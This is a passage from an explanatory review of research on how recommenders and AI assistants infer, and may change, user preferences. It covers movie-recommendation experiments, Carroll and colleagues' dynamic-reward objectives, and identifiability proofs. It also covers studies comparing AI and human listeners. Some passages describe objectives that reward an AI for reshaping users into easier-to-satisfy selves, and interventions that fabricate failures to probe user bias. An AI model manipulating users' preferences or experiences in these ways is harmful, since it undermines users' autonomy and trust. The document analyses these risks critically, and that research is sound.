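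For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and split them, in rank order, into groups of three. From each group, they randomly chose one film as a control, another that could appear only in a survey, and a third that the site could also recommend. This gave each user 250 films of each kind, closely matched in predicted appeal.

When users visited the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films from the survey-only and recommendation sets. If a user had not seen a film, she predicted the rating she would give it and said how sure she was. Afterwards the home page showed eight "top picks" from the recommendation set, along with the site's predicted ratings. The survey made users consider a film without recommending it, so the survey-only films show the effect of being reminded that a film exists.

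The study ran from March to October 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users. Among groups in which at least one film had appeared in the survey or as a recommendation, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the survey-only films and 3.2% of the recommendable ones. (The paper's introduction describes the last gain, 1.8 percentage points, as relative to the controls, but its results table adds it to the effect of the survey.)

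These figures use a strict measure that accounts for when people said they had watched a film. If any new rating counts as a viewing, the survey alone added 1.1 points and recommendation a further 1.3. This looser measure may include films that users had seen long before, so the strict one is more convincing, but recommendation had an effect on both.

A broad change in taste can't explain the result, because the experiment randomised films within each person. If six months on the site had given a user a taste for horror, she would have watched more horror films from all three sets, since randomisation had spread horror films evenly among them. Anything else that changed the person as a whole would also cancel out of the comparison.

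The evidence that recommendations worked by changing beliefs is weaker. Users were more likely to watch films that they expected to rate highly and felt sure about. But on average, recommending a film had no detectable effect on how sure they were or on how close their predicted rating was to the site's. Effects appeared only for films they had been unsure about. At the highest level of uncertainty, a recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and brought the user's predicted rating about 0.05 stars closer to the site's.

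These changes are small, given that recommendations more than doubled viewing. This is possibly because the researchers could only ask again about films that users still hadn't watched, so they missed the cases where a recommendation had been most persuasive. Recommendations also prompted people to find out more, raising the chance that they opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. People who opened the page changed their expectations more, but they had chosen to open it, so that comparison is not experimental.

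Mere exposure is another possible explanation. Recommended films appeared on the home page as well as in the survey, so users saw them more often and may have come to like them more as a result. The experiment didn't measure liking separately from expectation. It shows that recommendations can change choices without changing general tastes, and information is a plausible reason, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from information. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) take a firmer view in a revised version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, concluding that information mattered more than making people consider additional films, particularly for less experienced consumers.

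A user model like the one from 2022 would misclassify this effect as a change in preferences, because its choice rule depends on preferences and the slate's contents and has no separate term for the user's beliefs about an item. A rise from 1.4% to 3.2% increases the log-odds of watching by about 0.85. If β is 1, the model has to treat this as a 0.85 increase in how much she values the film, even if she has always enjoyed the genre and has only learned that the film exists.

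Recording people's beliefs before they choose would help. From March 2023 to May 2024, the MovieLens home page asked members to guess how they would rate films they hadn't seen. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues released data from the project in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), warning that respondents were not representative and that the guesses covered only part of the catalogue. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compares the guesses with later ratings and finds that people predicted their own ratings better than the recommender did.

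With such data, an analyst can compare what a member expected with how she felt afterwards. Suppose she starts watching more documentaries. If she now expects to like them more but rates them no higher after watching, she has probably learned something about documentaries. If her ratings of similar documentaries have also risen, her taste may have changed, or she may just be using the scale differently.

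### Which self to serve

Even if an analyst solved all of these problems and knew exactly how every recommendation changed every user, the company would still have to decide which preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues addressed this question in their 2024 paper, the source of the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores each step. A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a set of cognitive states, written θ, which again combine preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The rule for change becomes

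T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, leads to s′ and θ′. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.

The same step can now have several scores, one for each version of the person. If one course of action is best by every version's scores, there is no conflict. Otherwise, someone has to choose a formula that combines the scores across a whole history into one number, and that formula determines how much each version's judgement counts.

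Suppose Bob's case runs for five steps, with each exposure again worth −100 to his initial self and +100 to the believer he becomes. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it unless his AI assistant encourages him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and values each step at −10. Suppose his initial self would value each step of encouragement at +10, and doing nothing is worth 0 to every version of both men.

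| Who judges the five steps | Bob: always show conspiracy content | Derek: always encourage poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self | −500 | +50 |
| Each self at the time | +300 | −30 |
| Final self | +500 | −50 |

A system that serves people's initial preferences leaves Bob alone but leads Derek into a life he hates. A system that serves their preferences at each moment, or their final preferences, spares Derek but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

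The 2022 penalty also has this problem. It adds the scores of the current, initial and natural selves. Without encouragement, Derek's natural self is the same as his initial one, so encouraging him scores −30 + 50 + 50 = 70, which is better than doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | What it maximises | How it can fail |
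|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score from the self at that step | Rewards changing people into selves who are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | All steps' scores from the last self | Permits any influence that the last self approves of |
| Initial reward | All steps' scores from the first self | Locks in old preferences, or makes the later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Scores from the selves the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on that natural course, and still pushes Derek |
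| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only if preferences follow their natural course | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | The current self's score for the next step only | Still favours clickbait, which pleases now and erodes trust later |
| Privileged reward | Scores from one self that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose, and can still move the person away from that self |
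| ParetoUD | The best outcome that leaves no possible self worse off than without the system | Often allows only inaction, as in Bob's case |

Existing systems already roughly optimise some of these objectives. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks approximate the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on preference labels can approximate the final-reward objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement.

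We can't conclude from Bob's numbers alone that influencing him is wrong. Suppose he dreads exercise, values the first session at −100, and comes to value every later one at +100. The states, actions and scores are the same as before, but many people would now want the system to encourage him. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where changing the story can make objectionable influence welcome. They conclude that the structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective.

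Although θ includes beliefs, Carroll and colleagues think a change in belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function. They suggest that a designer could score each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. This approach would work in Bob's case if he likes conspiracy content only because he thinks it is true, but the designer would have to decide which of his beliefs are false. It would not help in Derek's case if he always knew that a poet's life would make him unhappy and wanted it anyway.

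## A proof that a log of actions can be uninformative

Carroll and colleagues hoped that logs from many different recommenders would make their user model more reliable. But Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that no log of actions, however long, can distinguish a user who misperceives how well things turn out from one who perceives accurately but gets different results, because both make the same choices.

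### A user who learns by trying

The proof uses a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model of learning by trial and error. A user repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and each pick either succeeds or fails. Each arm has a fixed success rate that the user doesn't know. For example, the arms might be a warm assistant that solves 70% of the user's problems and a plain one that solves 40%.

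She has to balance using the assistant that has worked better so far against trying the other one again. Biechy and colleagues assume that she does this by *Thompson sampling*. For each assistant, she has a range of success rates she considers plausible given its results so far. Before each choice, she draws one rate at random from each range. She picks the assistant with the higher draw, then updates its range based on the result. An assistant she has hardly tried has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow and she usually settles on the assistant that seems to work better.

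The observer is an AI system that sees which assistant she picks each time, but not whether it solved her problem.

### Two users with the same log

Now suppose she misreads some of the results. A success registers as a success with probability u, and a failure registers as a success with probability v. Biechy and colleagues call this a *static* bias because u and v never change and don't depend on what she expects. If an assistant's true success rate is μ, it seems to her to succeed at the rate

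ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

If u is 0.8 and v is 0.1, the warm assistant seems to the first user to succeed 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 59% of the time, and the plain one 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 38% of the time. A second user perceives every result accurately, but her warm and plain assistants actually succeed 59% and 38% of the time.

| User | Warm: true rate | Warm: perceived rate | Plain: true rate | Plain: perceived rate |
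|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misperceives results | 70% | 59% | 40% | 38% |
| Perceives accurately | 59% | 59% | 38% | 38% |

The theorem states that if both users start with the same beliefs and use Thompson sampling, they are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices, however long.

The proof compares the two users one choice at a time. They start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to pick the warm assistant first. If they do, each has a 59% chance of perceiving a success. They are therefore equally likely to hold any given beliefs before the second choice, and so equally likely to make any given second choice. The same argument applies to every later round. For example, suppose both users initially consider all success rates equally plausible and start with the warm assistant. Each picks it again with probability 2/3 after a perceived success and 1/3 after a perceived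 failure, so the overall probability of picking it again is 0.59 × 2/3 + 0.41 × 1/3 = 53% for both.

Any rule that uses a log to guess whether a user is biased will therefore label both users biased at the same rate. If it wrongly labels the accurate user biased 30% of the time, it will also label the biased user biased only 30% of the time, and miss her bias the other 70%.

Biechy and colleagues checked this with simulated users. They trained two standard classifiers on 10,000 logs of each kind, with up to 800 choices per log, and estimated the accuracy of the best possible rule. All three had an accuracy of 0.500, plus or minus 0.003, which is no better than guessing. The language model Qwen3-4B scored between 0.488 and 0.507 on a smaller set of logs. These results confirm that the simulation behaves as the proof requires, but they aren't independent evidence about people.

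Adding the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the log wouldn't help if they recorded how the results seemed to her, because the proof shows that both users' perceived results also follow the same pattern. The observer needs some information about the true results. In the simulations, an observer who saw those results could tell the two users apart. Knowing the assistants' true success rates would also help. An observer who knew they were 70% and 40% would expect an accurate user to pick the warm assistant again after a first try 57% of the time, not 53%.

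Biechy and colleagues suggest that a company could learn about the true rates from many users who share the same environment. But users bring different problems to an assistant, so it may succeed more often for some than for others. If these differences can take any form, a population of biased users can produce the same logs as a population of accurate users.

In the example, the user can still find the better assistant despite the bias, because the warm one still seems to succeed more often. But one of the simulations used a bias that would mislead her, with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, so that failures looked like successes more often than actual successes did. With that bias, the warm assistant would seem to succeed 45% of the time and the plain one 60%. The user would come to prefer the assistant that helped her less, and an observer who assumed that her choices showed which one helped her more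 would recommend it to her.

### From misperception to changed preferences

The hidden trait in this theorem is biased perception. Both users want their problems solved throughout, so the theorem doesn't prove that preference shifts can't be detected from logs. Preference shifts raise a similar problem, though, because a choice depends on several hidden causes, and a change in one can exactly offset a change in another. A closer example is the users whose moods drifted on their own and whose choices matched what a preference shift would predict in sequences of every length. In other cases, given the right assumptions, the order of choices can distinguish a stable type from a preference shift.

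An earlier result applies to preferences more directly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns: what a person wants and how she acts on it. Someone who always picks the warm assistant may like warmth and choose well, or she may dislike warmth and reliably choose what she likes least. Both explanations fit every choice she will ever make, even though the second sounds absurd.

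Armstrong and Mindermann show that a general preference for simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one. They conclude that researchers need assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that they can't derive from behaviour alone. A researcher who has only a log of actions must likewise assume something about how preferences change before concluding that they have changed.

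### Making an option fail on purpose

Biechy and colleagues also study *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In their model, a user always recognizes a success, but the more confident she is in an option, the more likely she is to mistake its failure for a success. A few early successes can raise her confidence so much that she stops noticing later failures and never learns that another option is better. In one set of 4,000 simulated users, 1,824 settled on an option that succeeded only half the time and became almost certain that it always worked. In a log, they would look like people with a strong and stable preference.

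An observer who can influence the results can test for this bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly. An accurate user notices the failures and switches to another option, while a biased user keeps choosing the same one. In the main simulation, the user starts as if she had seen the option succeed five times and fail once, so she expects it to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an accurate user expects it to succeed 5/22 = 23% of the time, less than she expects of either alternative. A biased user who perceived all 16 as successes would expect 21/22 = 95%.

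Biechy and colleagues tested two versions. In one, the observer also forces the user to take the option every time and then watches her next free choice. In the other, she chooses freely and the observer makes the option fail whenever she picks it.

| Version | Rounds to separation | Forced failures for an accurate user |
|---|---|---|
| User must take the option | 16 | 16.1 |
| User chooses freely | 27 | 9.6 |

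*Separation* here means that the best guess of a user's kind from their actions would be right 95% of the time if both kinds were equally common. With forced choices, the mathematical guarantee was much weaker, at 260 rounds.

These low numbers depend on an extreme bias. Under the simulation's formula, a biased user who starts with 83% confidence initially notices only one failure in 3,600. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that she noticed one in twelve at first, the free-choice version took 34 rounds to reach separation. At one in nine, it didn't reach separation within 600 rounds, although the version with forced choices still did in 24. Each failure she notices lowers her confidence and makes the next one easier to notice, so she starts to behave like an accurate user.

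A language model also had trouble interpreting the test results. Given the choices and a record of the forced failures, Qwen3-4B identified users correctly 68% of the time when it saw forced choices and 55% when it saw free ones, even after 256 rounds. Its confidence scores contained more information, and at best they were higher for a biased user than for an accurate one in 92% of pairs.

Biechy and colleagues prove that logs fail for one bias and that interventions work for another. They leave open whether a log of ordinary choices could reveal confirmation bias, so they haven't shown that detecting it requires an intervention. If a user with a static bias never mistakes failures for successes, forced failures reveal nothing, because she perceives them all correctly, as an accurate user would. In the example with v = 0.1, she would mistake a tenth of the forced failures for successes, and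 the accurate user would mistake none. That difference could reveal her bias, but they don't work out how long it would take.

Biechy and colleagues didn't test any of this on people. They acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users, who might lose trust or leave. They call for randomised controls because a user who stopped choosing an assistant might be tired or annoyed rather than free of bias. They would also "strictly" prohibit fabricated outcomes, which risk manipulating the user's experience. Even the free-choice version raises problems of consent and openness, and could harm people whom the test wrongly labels as biased. A user who sticks with an assistant despite some failures may also be judging it correctly. The researchers recommend low-stakes tests that participants have agreed to, using real counter-evidence that participants can verify.

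### When the user is still finding out what she likes

A user who perceives everything accurately can still mislead an observer if she is learning what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many genres of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. Her choices change although her taste doesn't, so her log may seem to show a preference shift when she has only updated her beliefs.

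How much an observer can infer from such a log depends on how the user learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find an option that is about as good for her as any other, but can't tell how much she likes the rest. For example, someone who watches only thrillers may love them and dislike everything else, or may like all genres equally. Both explanations fit her choices, and seeing more of the same choices won't show which is right.

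The observer can learn more if the person keeps choosing other options occasionally, at rates that reflect how much she likes them. In the second model, she applies the same kind of formula as the recommender's users to her current estimates of how much she likes each genre. Her estimates approach her true tastes over time. If she eventually picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and dramas 10%, and her consistency β is 1, her liking for thrillers exceeds her liking for comedies by ln(60/30) = 0.69.

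Her early exploration distorts this calculation less as she makes more choices. Suppose she spreads her first 100 choices evenly and then follows the 60/30/10 pattern. After 1,000 choices, her overall shares give thrillers a lead of 0.64 over comedies, and after 10,000 choices the lead is 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind on the error, provided that she has tried every option and the observer knows β. They conjecture, but don't prove, that a similar guarantee is possible for the gap between the choice probabilities the observer predicts and those her true tastes imply.

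The method only works if she is approaching a fixed taste, and not if a recommender changes what she enjoys along the way.

A person's choices while she is learning can also show preferences that her later choices don't, if the observer sees the results. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) imagine a person choosing between two actions, each of which gives her an apple half the time and a banana half the time. Once she knows this, she has no reason to favour either action, so her choices don't show which fruit she prefers. While she is still learning the odds, she may repeat an action that gave her an apple and drop one that gave her a banana, which suggests that she prefers apples.

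But the observer has to know that the person is learning. In a simulation with 25 possible sets of preferences, Giles and Chan started the observer at 4% confidence in each. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who wrongly assumed that the person had finished learning was still barely more than 4% confident in the true set.

An observer who can't see the results of a person's choices can sometimes still help her. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that sees which arms a person picks but not what she gets from them. They find that a person who does better alone doesn't necessarily do better with the robot's help. How well she does with the robot depends on how much her choices reveal about the results she has seen.

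### When the system picks the options

Users also choose from different options. An app may decide what to offer someone by predicting what she will choose, and this can make stable tastes look like an effect of the offer. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, illustrates this with a food-delivery platform.

Half of the users prefer Aki, a sushi restaurant, and half prefer Bella Napoli, a pizzeria. The platform then adds Chiyo, an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from. It expects Chiyo to appeal to sushi lovers, so it shows the menu with Chiyo to sushi lovers 90% of the time and to pizza lovers 10% of the time. Each cell below gives a share of all users.

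| Menu shown | Chose Aki | Chose Bella Napoli | Chose Chiyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Chiyo | 5% | 45% | Not offered |
| With Chiyo | 45% | 5% | 0% |

Aki gets 5/50 = 10% of the orders from the short menu and 45/50 = 90% of those from the long one. Nobody's preference has changed, and half of the users would choose Aki from either menu. The rates differ because the platform showed the menus to different people, which is a case of selection. An analyst might wrongly conclude that seeing Chiyo makes people want sushi from Aki.

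Wang proves that any pattern of choices across menus could come from people with fixed rankings, if the platform can assign menus in any way. The same table could also come from a platform that assigned menus at random, if seeing Chiyo raised the share choosing Aki from 10% to 90%. So these records alone can't show whether the menu changed what people wanted.

Even if the analyst assumes that rankings are fixed, the records still rule out some possibilities. To find them, the analyst must count users as shares of the whole population instead of looking at each menu separately. Both menus offered Aki and Bella Napoli, so everyone who chose Aki, 5% + 45% = 50% of users, prefers it to Bella Napoli. The other 50% have the opposite preference. If everyone saw the short menu, exactly half would choose Aki.

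If everyone saw the long menu, the 45% who chose Aki from it would do so again, and the 50% who chose Bella Napoli when they could have had Aki would not choose Aki. The other 5% chose Aki from the short menu and might have preferred Chiyo if they had seen it. Aki's share would therefore be between 45% and 50%, so adding Chiyo can't have increased it. Wang proves that these bounds are the narrowest that the data allow without further assumptions.

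### One assignment rule in several cities

The bounds can be wide when more people choose the new option. Suppose the platform also operates in a second city, where 30% of users like Aki best, 40% like Bella Napoli best, and 30% like Chiyo best and Aki second. It shows the long menu 90% of the time to both Aki's fans and Chiyo's.

In this city, 6% of all users see the short menu and choose Aki, and 36% see it and choose Bella Napoli. From the long menu, 27% of all users choose Aki, 4% choose Bella Napoli and 27% choose Chiyo. The bounds then imply only that between 33% and 60% of users would choose Aki if everyone saw the short menu. The uncertainty comes from the 27% who choose Chiyo, since we can't tell from their orders whether they prefer Aki to Bella Napoli.

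Wang shows how data from both cities can give an exact answer under two assumptions. The platform must use the same assignment rule in both cities, and a user's chance of seeing a menu must depend only on what she would choose from it. Let g be the chance that someone who would choose Aki from the short menu sees that menu, and h the same chance for someone who would choose Bella Napoli. Dividing the observed share choosing Aki from the short menu by g gives the share who would choose it if everyone saw that menu, and dividing by h does the same for Bella Napoli. The two shares must add up to 1 in each city:

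First city: 0.05/g + 0.45/h = 1

Second city: 0.06/g + 0.36/h = 1.

The only solution is g = 0.1 and h = 0.9, which is the rule the platform used. So 0.06/0.1 = 60% of users in the second city would choose Aki from the short menu. The cities must differ in taste, because two cities with the same tastes would give the same equation twice. A menu with three options has three unknown chances, so it requires at least three cities.

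The comparison can also show that an assumption is false. Suppose that 10% of all users in the second city had chosen Aki from the short menu and 40% had chosen Bella Napoli. The solution would then be g = h = 0.5, as if the platform had assigned the short menu at random. Under that solution, only 10% of users in the first city would prefer Aki to Bella Napoli, but 45% of all users there chose Aki from the long menu, which also included Bella Napoli. Fixed rankings and a single assignment rule of this kind can't produce both figures. Seeing Chiyo may have changed what people chose, or the platform may have used different rules in the two cities. Wang notes that such a contradiction doesn't show which assumption is false.

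An analyst with only one city could use information about individual users instead. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, give extra weight to choices from menus that people like the chooser rarely see. If order histories showed who loved sushi, each sushi lover's choice from the short menu would count 1/0.1 = 10 times and each pizza lover's 1/0.9 = 1.11 times. Aki's 5% and Bella Napoli's 45% would both become 50%, the correct share. In records of hotel bookings and commuting, accounting for who saw which options made the recorded choices more consistent with rational choice. However, this approach needs recorded characteristics that capture how preferences affected the menus, and the data usually don't include a user's stable type.

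Wang's method also assumes that the assignment rule stays fixed while the analyst collects the data. Many recommenders update their predictions after every choice, so what a user sees today depends on what she chose yesterday. Wang leaves that case for future work. It would also include an assistant that updates its user model after each conversation and uses it to decide which answers to offer next.

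## Choose a partner, then be assigned one: a test of selection against shift

Logs seldom record what a user wanted before a system decided what to show her, but an experiment can ask her first. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with another person or with an AI, randomly assigned them one or the other, and then asked which they would choose next time. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) calls this a *fully randomized preference design* and traces it to a 1996 paper by Torgerson and colleagues.

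Shi and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with GPT-4o in autumn 2025 (Study 2) and with Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026 (Study 3). Participants described a significant emotional experience from the past month, rated what they expected from an AI partner and from a human one, and said which they would prefer. They then had a five-minute text chat with a listener, either an AI or another participant. The AI and human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive, and participants knew which they were talking to. The main analysis covers 944 people.

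### Two comparisons in one table

The design sorts people into four groups. Shi and colleagues report the size of each group, the overall share of each arm that chose AI afterwards, and regression results for each initial choice. The percentages below fit all these figures to within about a percentage point.

| First choice | Got an AI: share choosing AI next time | Got a human: share choosing AI next time |
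|---|---|---|
| AI | 89% of 358 people | 66% of 258 people |
| Human | 30% of 171 people | 11% of 157 people |

Let C be a person's first choice, Z the partner that chance gave her, and Y her choice afterwards. The table allows two contrasts:

Selection: P(Y = AI | C = AI, Z) − P(Y = AI | C = human, Z)

Shift: P(Y = AI | C, Z = AI) − P(Y = AI | C, Z = human).

The selection contrast compares people in the same column, who were assigned the same kind of partner but had wanted different kinds. It is 59 percentage points in the AI arm and 55 in the human arm. These gaps reflect differences people already had, including in belief as well as taste.

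The shift contrast compares people in the same row, who made the same first choice but were then randomly assigned different partners. It measures the effect of spending five minutes with an AI instead of a stranger. The effect is 23 points among people who had chosen AI and 19 points among those who had chosen a human. As in the coin-toss trial of the two assistants, it may reflect new beliefs as well as new tastes.

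Both explanations are therefore partly right here. People's prior preferences affected their next choice two to three times as much as the partner they met did, although longer exposure might change that ratio.

The shift contrast doesn't depend on honest answers. Shi and colleagues worry that some participants may have asked for one partner in the hope of getting the other. Those participants would be in the wrong row, but chance would still have decided their partners. The comparison across the row would therefore still measure an effect, though on people who *said* they wanted AI rather than people who did. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) draws the same distinction for a related design in which people may not take the option that chance assigns them. Its main result holds even if people report untruthfully, but the result can be read as a fact about preferences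 only if they report truthfully.

### Why change within one group misleads

Of the people who chose a human partner but were assigned an AI, 30% chose an AI the next time. This group included only people who had just chosen a human, so the share choosing AI started at zero and could not fall. The 30% alone therefore doesn't show that the AI changed their preferences.

Noise alone would make it rise. Under the types account of the warm and plain assistants, 18% of those who chose the plain assistant in the first week choose the warm one in the second. If answers about AI and human partners are as noisy, almost a fifth of each group will switch even if the conversations have no effect.

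The other arm, where people wanted a human and got one, gives a fairer comparison. Of these people, 11% also chose AI next time, and a conversation with an AI can't have caused that. Noise affects both arms alike, so subtracting one rate from the other removes it and leaves the 19-point difference.

### Who rated the AI more highly

Among people who had chosen AI, those assigned an AI rated the conversation higher than those assigned a human, by 1.09 points for enjoyment, 1.15 for wanting to continue and 1.22 for satisfaction, on scales from 1 to 7. Among people who had chosen a human, those assigned an AI gave significantly higher ratings only for satisfaction, by 0.52 points, and only when the researchers pooled the two studies.

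Studies that let participants choose freely can't make this comparison. In *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, participants chose a human for empathy in about 60% of trials but rated the responses higher when they chose AI. The ratings could be higher because the AI responses were better, or because of who chose AI and when. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that both matter. When participants were randomly assigned a listener, the AI did better than the human, but mostly among those who had already wanted an AI.

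Participants made the first choice themselves, so the results don't show that choosing the AI made its support better. People may enjoy getting what they asked for, or the people who ask for an AI may be the ones who like talking to it. Among people assigned a human, those who had asked for one gave ratings no higher than those who had wanted an AI, which is some evidence that getting what they asked for doesn't generally raise people's ratings. The AI also seems to have treated both groups alike, since a language model scored its replies as equally empathetic whichever partner the person had wanted.

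### Most of the movement was away from AI

After the conversation, 70.1% of the AI arm and 45.5% of the human arm chose AI for next time, a gap of 24.6 percentage points. Adding up the groups gives the share of each arm that initially chose AI.

| Arm | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 358 (67.7%) | 371 (70.1%) | +13 people |
| Human (415 people) | 258 (62.2%) | 189 (45.5%) | −69 people |

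The arms already differed by 5.5 points before anyone talked to a partner. Averaging the two shift contrasts, weighted by how many people made each first choice, removes this difference and leaves an effect of about 21.5 points.

In the AI arm, about 52 people switched to AI and 39 switched away, a difference that could easily be chance. In the human arm, about 87 switched away from AI and 18 switched to it. Shi and colleagues write that interacting with AI increased people's willingness to choose it again. This is true in comparison with the human arm, but most of the difference arose because talking to a human stranger made people less inclined to choose AI.

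The ratings suggest why. People who had chosen AI expected a human to be more judgmental, by 1.93 points on a 7-point scale. After talking to a human, participants rated their partner 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected. Many of those who chose AI may have wanted to avoid a stranger's judgement, which turned out to be less harsh than they expected.

However, the two questions differed. The first asked whether people would rather discuss the experience they had just described with an AI or with another participant. The second asked about their next significant emotional experience and offered an AI or a "human stranger". The new wording might have changed answers in both arms. If it lowered the share choosing AI by 10 points, then talking with the AI would have raised that share by about 12 points and talking with the human would have lowered it by about 7, so the AI would account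 for most of the gap between the arms.

A third arm could help measure each partner's effect separately. Its participants would answer the first question, spend five minutes on an unrelated task, and then answer the second. Any change in their answers would reflect noise and the new wording, so subtracting it from the changes in the other arms would give the effect of each partner. Without this arm, the experiment measures only the difference between talking to an AI and talking to a stranger.

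Shi and colleagues also had participants rate, before and after the conversation, how much they wanted to talk to each kind of partner, and reported the results in a supplement. These ratings can show changes that a binary choice misses, since someone who already preferred AI and came away liking it more would rate it higher but make the same choice. If participants in the AI arm came to want to talk to an AI more, the small change in their choices would understate the AI's effect. But the ratings also lack a no-conversation group for comparison.

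### Who ended up in each arm

Some participants were not assigned a partner at random. A human listener had to be online at the same time, and if nobody was free within three minutes, the survey moved the participant to the AI arm. This happened before participants learned who their partner was, so their reaction to the partner couldn't have affected who was moved. But the AI arm contains extra people who arrived when few others were online, and they may have differed from the rest. The usual check is to analyse people by their original assignment, though this would dilute the effect because the people who were moved did talk to an AI.

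A second problem with Study 2 is that about 150 of its 850 participants got their condition because of when they joined. After 600 recruits, the human arm was short of people, so the researchers sent the next 100 there. They meant to return to random assignment for the final 50, but a survey setting sent them all to the AI arm. The researchers then randomly discarded 34 of those 50 and recruited 34 new people for the human arm.

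That error doesn't explain the unequal starting shares. In Study 2, 68.8% of the AI arm and 67.4% of the human arm had initially chosen AI. In Study 3, for which Shi and colleagues report no such error, the shares were 66.5% and 56.2%. A difference that large would occur in only about 2% of fair random assignments.

Exclusions are a more likely cause, although chance remains possible. The researchers removed people who reported technical trouble, whose human partner dropped out, or whose chat contained fewer than three messages from either side. These rules removed 11% of the AI arm but about 22% of the people in the human arm who were there to share an experience. People who wanted an AI but got a stranger may have been more likely to stop typing. If so, the human arm lost some of the people keenest on AI, which would lower the share preferring AI both before and after the conversation.

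Comparing people with the same first choice corrects for part of this, but not for any tendency of the keenest people in each group to leave. At the extreme, if everyone excluded from the human arm would have chosen AI afterwards and everyone excluded from the AI arm would have chosen a human, the share choosing AI would be about 58% in the human arm and 62% in the AI arm. The exclusions could account for much of the gap, but not all of it. Shi and colleagues also report that the results hardly changed when they kept everyone who had talked to their assigned partner.

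### Better information or a different taste

People who chose a human partner had different expectations from those who chose an AI. Participants reported these expectations in Study 1, a survey of 229 people with no conversation, and in the first part of Studies 2 and 3. Those who chose a human expected 2.24 points more emotional support from a human than from an AI, and about equal judgement from both. Those who chose an AI expected almost equal support from both, but much less judgement from the AI. Participants made their choice before reporting their expectations in Study 1, and after reporting them in Studies 2 and 3. The pattern was the same in either order, so people were probably not just inventing reasons for a choice they had already made.

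The people in the table's two rows therefore differ in their beliefs as well as their preferences. Two people may both want a listener who won't judge them but choose differently because only one expects a stranger to be harsh.

Talking to the AI for five minutes changed some of these beliefs. People rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected and found it 0.52 points less judgmental. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) also find that people consider AI support effective in large part because it is more empathetic than they expected, and their studies likewise relied on what people reported immediately afterwards. The effect on people's next choices may therefore be only a belief update.

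One result suggests that a single belief is not the whole explanation. Talking to the AI led people who had wanted a human to raise their rating of its support to the level that AI choosers had expected beforehand. Yet only 30% of them chose AI next time, compared with 89% of AI choosers who had talked to one. They may still have expected more support from a human, or wanted a human for reasons the questionnaire didn't cover. Participants rated only the partner they had met, so the data can't show how they compared the two afterwards.

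Asking everyone to rate both partners again would help. So would showing some people transcripts of others' conversations with the AI instead of having them talk to it. If reading transcripts changed choices as much as talking did, new beliefs would be enough to explain the effect. If talking changed choices more, something about the experience itself would matter, such as growing comfortable with the AI.

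### A month of daily conversations

A choice made a minute after a pleasant chat may not last, so Shi and colleagues' fourth study uses a 28-day trial that OpenAI ran with researchers at the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first report on the trial and covers loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence.

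Participants talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to one of three topic groups. One group received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for. Another received impersonal prompts, such as how historical events shaped technology, and the third could discuss anything. Unlike the earlier studies, this one randomized the kind of conversation rather than the partner, since everyone talked to an AI.

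On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could tick more than one.

| Assigned topic | Ticked chatbot: start | Ticked chatbot: end | Ticked human: start | Ticked human: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
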